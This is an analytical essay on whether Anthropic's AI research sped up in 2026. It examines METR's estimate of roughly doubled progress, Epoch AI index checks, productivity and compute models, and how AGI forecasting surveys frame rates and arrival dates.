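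The two April estimates differ because a single strong model can look like a new trend. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line through Anthropic's earlier frontier models, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Suppose that it was a one-time jump and that progress before and after it continued at the old rate. The apparent increase then depends on how long a period the jump is spread over:

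apparent rate ÷ old rate = 1 + jump ÷ (old rate × years)

| Time since the chosen breakpoint | 2 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate ÷ old rate | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

After a one-time jump in capability, the rate of progress it seems to imply falls each month because the same gain is spread over more time, whereas a lasting increase would keep that rate high. In April 2026, only two months after Opus 4.6, it was too early to tell from Anthropic's data which had happened.

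Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1 point above the old line. Because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not move the frontier or change the estimates of acceleration. Its score suggests that the advance had not yet spread to all of Anthropic's models.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the essay about Mythos Preview, shows how treating a single gain as a rate of progress can lead to an overestimate. The essay's by-eye estimate of the gain over Opus 4.6 is roughly 8 points, or about six months of earlier progress. The "eight months" in the title instead comes from multiplying the ratio of 4.28 by the two months between the models. From a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the essay projected 87 hours for Mythos Preview, more than two working weeks. Measurements on METR's longer tasks have since put newer models,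 including GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week, so the projection was probably too high by at least a factor of two.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already looked at Anthropic's progress from outside. For the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model and tested it on five tasks. It tried to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Testing one finished model can provide some evidence on the first question, but the second is about the company's history, which is hard to reconstruct without its internal records.

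For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic opened many of those records. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its findings on 5 November. The evidence, as Mowshowitz sets it out from the report, included:

- AECI and other benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- past measurements of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how strong they were;
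- the computing power used for training in various areas, and spending on AI agents;
- numbers of staff, and records of who had contributed to which advances;
- staff surveys, amounts of code written, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously;
- about 15 interviews with key employees, on an agreed range of subjects that left out the most sensitive ones.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know the most at the company about measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the AI companies METR evaluates give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

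METR concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that software or a model can grade. The estimate draws on all the evidence, including the interviews. The most precise figure, based on the AECI alone, is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 15 points a year, as in the Mythos Preview card, the new one is about 29.

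METR also wrote that it would not be surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is a judgment, though some accounts print it as a confidence interval and Mowshowitz abbreviates it that way. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to the scores, so it would be just as narrow if the AECI were a poor measure of what the models can do. The wider range leaves some room for that possibility.

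The result is hard to check, mainly because the public can see so little of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. The conclusions did depend on it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it.

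Anthropic said the cuts protected confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" and add to the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods, but it is less convincing as a reason to withhold any evidence that would show only how much faster Anthropic is moving.

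The cuts probably did not reverse the main finding, since METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and McCandlish said that many of them matched his own. His agreement is weak independent confirmation, though, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and investors like rapid progress. But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

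On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compares Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. If so, Anthropic's published estimates had lagged behind the actual acceleration, which fits the rise from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9. But the three estimates use different sets of models, and 1.5 was a minimum, so they don't show that progress sped up further between September and November.

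McCandlish also announced that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks".

### How well the doubling holds up

Anthropic built the AECI and chose what to put in it, so an index it doesn't control is a useful check. In Epoch AI's scores, the best public Claude model rose from 126.5 at the end of February 2024 to 146.9 at the end of September 2025, a rate of 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 by 9 June 2026, with Fable 5, a rate of 22.4 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the later period runs to 24 July, when Claude Opus 5 came out but did not outscore Fable 5, the ratio falls to 1.5. If Fable 5 is excluded, so that Opus 5 holds the company's record, the ratio falls to 1.4.

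Anthropic's public models improved faster even on an outside index, but by less than METR found, and much of the difference comes from one model. Mowshowitz always doubted that the only change was one step at Mythos. He thinks that was a defensible reading of the public data, but that the unreleased models rule it out. The Indian Express lists three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Including new unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, in the Haiku 5.5 card, to 1.9.

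The size of the jump partly supports him. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points a year would add about 12 extra points over twelve months, and the single jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview is less than half of that. A line fitted through many models evenly spaced in time can exaggerate a jump by up to half, but that would raise the apparent ratio only to about 1.6. Anthropic must have made other gains beyond the old trend to reach 1.9. However, 1.6 is still inside METR's confidence interval, so the interval alone does not rule out one large jump followed by steady progress.

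Including unreleased models can also distort a trend if old and new models are dated differently. Companies often finish training a model some time before they release it. Suppose the older models in a series are dated by their release, but the newest is dated by the end of its training, two months before its release. A year of progress would then appear to take ten months, and the rate would look a fifth too high, which could turn a true ratio of 1.6 into 1.9.

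The measured rate also depends on which tasks the index includes. If Todd is right that the AECI leans towards coding and agentic work, it favours the work that Anthropic has the strongest reasons to train for. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The finding is explicitly about well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI's WeirdML result is a reason not to assume that other abilities improved as fast.

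The slow baseline that METR warns about is less of a problem because the baseline in METR's overall estimate starts in March 2024, just before the ECI began rising faster. It therefore leaves out most of the year after GPT-4, when the public frontier hardly moved. The baseline already includes the faster progress of 2024, so the doubling is a further increase. If both increases are real and the two indices are comparable, Anthropic was improving about three and a half times as fast in 2026 as the whole frontier was before April 2024.

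What the result means for the rest of the industry depends partly on whether Anthropic was catching up. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its best public model was 3.1 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on the ECI. The following June, Fable 5 put it 0.8 points ahead of its closest rival. Almost 4 of the 15.6 points Anthropic gained in between went into closing that gap and taking the lead. Matching a rival is easier than being first, so a company that is behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while even if nobody's research has sped up.

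Counting all companies together removes the effect of individual companies catching up with the frontier. The public frontier moved about 1.4 times as fast after October 2025 as in the thirteen months before if the later period stops at Fable 5, and about 1.2 times as fast if it runs to August. These figures are consistent with a real but moderate increase across the industry, and also with no lasting increase.

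Catching up is a poor explanation for Anthropic's most recent gains, though, because all three unreleased models finished training after Fable 5 had taken the lead in June. Whether Anthropic was still ahead when they finished depends on what unreleased models OpenAI and Google had at the time.

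## How much of the increase comes from AI doing AI research?

An AI company can speed up without help from AI. It can hire more researchers, spend more on computing, buy better training data or find a new way to train its models. Reasoning models brought a large jump in benchmark scores in 2024, when AI could do very little research by itself. Anthropic's revenue and spending grew quickly in the same months that its staff came to rely on Claude. Anything that grew over that period will correlate with the faster rise in Claude's scores, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the cause.

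The progress multiplier is the rate of AI progress with AI's help divided by the rate without it. It has to be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved in 2026 without Claude. METR started from the measured speed-up and tried to judge how much of it other causes could explain. Other researchers have started from how much AI helps one person and used that to estimate the effect on the whole company. Their results suggest that other causes could explain more of the speed-up.

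### METR's estimate

According to findings Mowshowitz quotes, METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). Training compute kept growing, but the earlier rate of progress already reflected that growth, so compute could have raised the rate further only by growing faster.

METR estimates that AI's share of the speed-up in October 2026 is roughly 80%, Infobae reports, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without it would have been 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for other values, including speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, which would not surprise METR.

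| Total speed-up | Multiplier if AI's share is 50% | Multiplier if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Anthropic could therefore be moving twice as fast as before even though AI alone has not doubled its pace. These multipliers slightly understate AI's total effect because AI was already helping a little in the baseline period.

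The 80% figure also applies only to the end of the period. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If AI's share rose steadily from 20% to 80% while the speed-up stayed the same size, AI would have produced only half of the extra progress over the year.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These limits are compatible with a large speedup. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the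 possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and adds that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding may be compatible with METR's, because money spent on running AI agents pays for AI to do research. The same work could therefore count as spending in an account of Anthropic's inputs and as AI's contribution in METR's. The two findings conflict only if the spending would have sped up research about as much without any AI doing the work.

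### What people believe and what a stopwatch finds

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for several years. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the trial. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and all recorded their screens.

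Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. One participant, Quentin Anthony, compared using AI to pressing a button with a 1% chance of solving the whole problem, which he found much more fun than working through the problem slowly.

The slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, because models have become far better and the sample was only 16 people working on familiar code. METR tried to update the result, but developers' higher expectations of AI distorted the trial. Someone who expects AI to save a whole day on a task has a good reason not to enter it in an experiment that might forbid AI. METR (2026) concludes that the follow-up was missing the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably the developers who use it most, so it likely underestimates how much AI helps. Lower pay ($50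 an hour instead of $150) may also have discouraged some people. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were lost to this selection, which limits the error, but it expects the problem to get worse as models improve.

Surveys don't have this problem, but they do have the one that the trial uncovered. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported a speed-up by a factor of 3, but an increase in the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. The difference makes sense because people use AI for many things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Respondents estimated that in March 2025, around the time when METR's trial measured a slowdown, AI was already raising the value of their work by a factor of 1.3. Both results could be true, since the respondents did many kinds of work. But METR's own staff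 gave lower answers than any other group, and METR suspects this is because they had the trial in mind.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In a March 2026 company survey, the median answer was that AI had multiplied their output by 4. By October, users of the best internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

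METR calls the Slack polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't produce an equal gain for the whole company. It had already criticized the staff survey in the February risk report for its small sample and coarse questions. However, overconfidence of the size seen in the 2025 trial would explain only a small part of the gap between 12 and METR's doubling. The developers in that trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing 12 by 1.5 still gives 8. The rest of the gap most likely comes from the step from a person's output to a company's progress.

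### From a faster task to a faster researcher

A researcher who spends four hours of an eight-hour day on coding can finish in half an hour if AI makes coding eight times as fast. The other four hours of work still take four hours. The whole day's work now takes 4.5 hours, so total output rises by a factor of 8 ÷ 4.5, or about 1.8. In general:

gain in output = 1 ÷ (share of work unchanged + share sped up ÷ speed-up)

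| Share of work that AI speeds up | 8 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10 |

The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up soon limits the overall gain in productivity. By this formula, AI would have to speed up at least 92% of a person's previous work to make them 12 times as productive, even if it did that part instantly. This may be true for some engineers at Anthropic, but it is hard to believe for the average member of staff, particularly if AI still can't make the most important contributions to training a model.

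Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of the work AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. If that 26% took people no time and everything else took as long as before, output would be about 1.35 times as high. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

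The share could also rise without saving anyone time. If researchers ask Claude to run hundreds of minor experiments that nobody would have run by hand, Claude leads more of the work, but the rest of the work is no quicker. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. A model that overrates Claude's role would make the share too high, and switching partway through to a model that overrates it more would exaggerate the share's growth. The jump from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, and it is good evidence that AI's role changed a lot in six months, but it is much less useful for calculating how much research sped up.

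### Eight times as much code

The eight-hour-day example assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If they did, halving the time a day's work takes could at most double everything they produce, including code. But Anthropic has reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon study, uses this figure to argue that AI has more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This is his own view, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

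He starts with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If it was half, and AI helped only with coding, research output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is more than the 1.8 of the earlier example because under this formula researchers can replace some of their other work with coding. For instance, they might run ten quick tests of an idea instead of spending an afternoon thinking about which test to run.

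Nobody knows how easily code can replace other work in AI research. Kwa therefore tries a more general formula with an extra number, the elasticity of substitution, which is low when the two kinds of work need each other and high when one can stand in for the other. The answer hardly changes:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
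|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

When coding and other research work need each other, faster coding leads researchers to spend less time on code and more on everything else. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a great deal of time. When code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly the whole day coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount. The two effects roughly cancel for an eightfold increase. Kwa considers the top row unrealistic because it would mean Anthropic's researchers hardly code any more.

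He also considers the possibility that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. This lowers the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7.

All of these figures depend on a line of code in 2026 being equal to a line from before AI, which is doubtful because AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as the central value, which lowers the eightfold increase to 4.4 and the gain for researchers to about 2. He doubts that the true correction is much larger, because code per person more than doubled between late 2025 and early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

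A lot of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete rework of a project's statistics to run one check. People may write too much code because they enjoy it more than they used to. Anthropic also sells software, and code that improves a product can be very valuable to the company without improving the next model. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it is nearly worthless for research, the eightfold increase becomes 2.7-fold and the gain for researchers becomes about 1.6-fold.

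The result also depends on the share of time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes it was half but says he is very unsure. If the share was a third, the Cobb-Douglas gain is exactly 2 before any correction for long or useless code.

On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of a researcher's work. If AI made that part 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but a range from 1.6 to a little over 3 fits the evidence about as well, and one count of lines of code can't narrow that range much further.

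### From faster researchers to faster progress

A researcher who writes code twice as fast can test twice as many ideas only if there are enough computers to run the tests. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes this research compute from the compute that trains the final model. Researchers need research compute to tell good ideas from bad ones, and it would sit idle if they had no ideas to test.

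Both Tadepalli and Kwa use a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress here means better methods, not larger training runs. Research labor can come from people or from AI. If research compute stays the same, doubling researchers' productivity multiplies the rate of software progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling the rate of progress requires a 3.5-fold gain in productivity, and even the 12-fold gain from the Slack polls would increase the rate only 3.9-fold. The exponents are one researcher's estimate, but progress would still speed up by less than productivity rises as long as experiments need computing power.

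This explains how Kwa's estimate could agree with Anthropic's much more modest description of itself. The company wrote in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. Kwa's article gives the amount of code per person in three successive quarters, and his Cobb-Douglas formula and Greenblatt's exponents turn each amount into a speed of software progress:

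| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Gain in researcher's output | Speed of software progress with the same research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The right-hand column gives a high estimate of AI's effect because it doesn't correct for long or useless code. Even so, the estimate for late 2025 is fairly small. This supports METR's view that other causes mattered a good deal at first and that AI became the main cause later.

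Better software also accounts for only part of the yearly gain in frontier models' scores, about 54% by Ho and colleagues' estimates. Larger training runs account for the rest, and METR has ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training runs. If the same split applies at Anthropic, software progress must have become about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. The 1.8 in the table would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

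To get from 1.8 to 2.7 with AI's help alone, researchers would have to be about six times as productive as before. That is far above Kwa's estimate for the spring, though Anthropic had stronger models by October. More research compute could also account for the increase. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy proportionally more compute for their experiments. If both grew 2.7-fold, software progress would too, and a 2.7-fold gain in productivity is close to Kwa's estimate. The calculation is rough, since the 54% describes the whole industry in earlier years. But it suggests that Kwa's estimate and METR's doubling are easiest to reconcile if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out.

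Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50% once research compute is included. For example, if the pace of software progress doubles when labor and research compute both double, but would be only 1.46 times as fast if labor alone doubled, then labor alone accounts for 46% of the increase.

Whether to credit AI with the other 54% depends on why Anthropic bought the compute. If it did so only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the whole increase. If it would have bought the compute anyway, because it had the money and expected to need it, AI's share is much smaller. The truth is probably somewhere in between. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's figure of less than half may differ partly because they measure different things. A share of around half seems easier to defend from the public evidence than 80%, although METR had a great deal of evidence that isn't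 public.

### What could slow it down

The cause of a speed-up affects how long it is likely to last. A new training method may give one large gain and then no more, while help from AI can grow with every new model unless something else becomes scarce.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in algorithms, data, and the compute for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how close any bottleneck might be.

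Before the assessment, there were good reasons to expect AI's contribution to be limited. METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably to compensate. AI labor could be that input, but it doesn't remove the need for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, each further doubling of researchers' productivity speeds up software progress by less than 50% unless research compute also grows. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. By the same formula, this multiplies the effective input to research by 1.6 each year, even if AI makes researchers no faster than they already are.

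## What have forecasters predicted about the rate, and what about arrival?

Since late 2024, different groups of forecasters have put the arrival of general AI at 2028, 2032, 2042, 2050 and 2098. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions they answered. Forecasts of the rate of progress are fewer and mostly cover the few years after they were made, so some can already be checked.

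### Who decides that AGI has arrived

Metaculus uses checklists. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the harder Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which repeats some of the criteria. They require "a single unified software system", so a company can't combine several specialised programs. The two-hour Turing test lets people send text, images and audio. Somebody also has to test the system and announce it publicly, so a model that could pass every test would not count if nobody tested it.

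The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute settles its AGI question by a vote of the panel. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which this would happen.

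The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A footnote in the same post gives a different threshold, outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it's not entirely clear which one the panelists had in mind.

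The research project AI Impacts asks AI researchers when they think machines will be able to do everything people can do, but it has no procedure for deciding when that has happened, so nobody will score their answers.

Questions about the rate can be easier to settle. The panel also forecasts METR's 80% time horizon, and anyone can compare those forecasts with METR's published results.

### The dates

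On 26 July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for the easier checklist and October 2032 for the harder one.

In April and May 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100 and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the forecast implies. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, which is the 80% chance that it comes before 2100 multiplied by the 50% chance that, if it does, it comes by 2050. The experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, which gives an overall chance of 60% by then, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Combining group medians gives only a rough estimate, but this date is seven years later than the one usually quoted.

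AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the people invited replied, and that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

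A much smaller poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 produced far earlier dates. Of 103 researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The definition was easier to satisfy than the panel's, since it required a system to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. We can infer little about the field as a whole from a sample of 103.

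### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The clearest evidence that wording affects the answer comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labor. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

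Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for every task and in 2116 for every occupation.

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, one would expect the date for tasks to be the later one. The same gap appears in the other surveys:

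| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that machines would take over last. Full automation may seem further away to someone thinking about a surgeon than to someone thinking about "every task". People may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or answered about adoption despite the instructions. The question about tasks was also the only one that told them to assume science would continue without a major disruption.

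The form of the question affected the answers even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and the rest were given years and asked for probabilities. The first group's date for a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, which would be 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two quite different answers, and a change of a few years between surveys means little unless the questions stay the same. AI Impacts kept them nearly the same, so the trend towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than any single date.

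### Three years of progress in one

Forecasters also need to define acceleration. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI. The superforecasters had been in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament or had a very accurate record on a public forecasting site.

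The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Each year of that period would contain three years of progress at the earlier rate. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute grows a millionfold in six years. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

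Resolving this question would take some judgment. Someone would have to estimate how much more computing power an old model's methods would have needed to match a new model, if a team had about three months to adapt them. No benchmark covers models that far apart, so the study's definition relies on an imagined panel of experts who judge the models' relative economic value. This makes the rate question vaguer than Metaculus' checklists.

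The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Both groups thought physical computing power was unlikely to expand much faster. If a rapid speed-up did happen, they expected it to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training.

They then repeated the forecast under various assumptions. When they assumed that tests showed AI systems doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. Most of the disagreement disappeared because the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate while the experts hardly changed theirs. Assuming a score above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference, because many participants already expected such a score by 2027.

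The two groups disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The written explanations give a likely reason. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, which they predicted would transform energy use, whereas superforecasters were divided on whether such an acceleration implied AGI. Although METR and the institute had carefully defined a question about the rate, many participants answered the follow-up as a question about arrival. Eighteen people are far too few to show what forecasters in general think, and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR treats the results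 as only suggestive.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

When the LEAP panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon in spring 2026, the record stood at 1.5 hours. The medians were:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. It would reach eight hours only in 2030 if, from the beginning of 2027, it doubled about every two and a half years or more slowly. Some experts may expect such a slowdown, perhaps because money or computing power runs short. But it seems at least as likely that they answered the first question by extending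 a trend and the second by asking themselves when AI could do a full day's work, which feels much more like a question about arrival.

The first forecast was almost out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May, more than seven months before the end of the year, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The second may be out of date as well. If the working week reported from METR's November update means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon would already be about 7 to 10 hours, based on the usual ratio between the two. Based on the larger ratio that METR found for Claude Opus 4.5, it would be under four hours.

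### Slow, moderate and rapid

LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, also included three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, regardless of whether people use it. In the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, performs well-defined office tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent assistant, and writes songs as good as those of a major record label. Robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes.

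The other two appear in a later study that the institute took part in, which surveyed economists, AI specialists and superforecasters. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes moderate progress as AI that runs partly autonomous laboratories, writes high-quality novels and completes complex projects under supervision. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. Economists gave the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress.

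One critic objected that even the slow scenario assumes large advances, perhaps something close to AGI, and that respondents could not choose anything slower. Calling it "slow" and placing it at the bottom of the scale might also lead people to see such advances as the least they should expect. A member of the survey team replied that panelists chose the scenario that best matched their expectations, so "slow" also covered any slower progress. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that other survey questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

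The reply interprets the answers correctly, but under that interpretation they provide little information. Someone who expects no further progress and someone who expects robots in kitchens by 2030 would both choose "slow". The scenarios also describe a level of ability at a fixed date, so respondents who disagree about how capable AI is today can choose the same scenario while expecting very different rates of progress.

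A second objection led the Forecasting Research Institute to correct the wording of its report and of *Introducing LEAP*, its post about the panel. The institute had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but it reported their answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and one who thought this only slightly more likely than not would both answer 23%. Their answer doesn't give the probability of rapid progress, just as predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't give her chance of winning the election.

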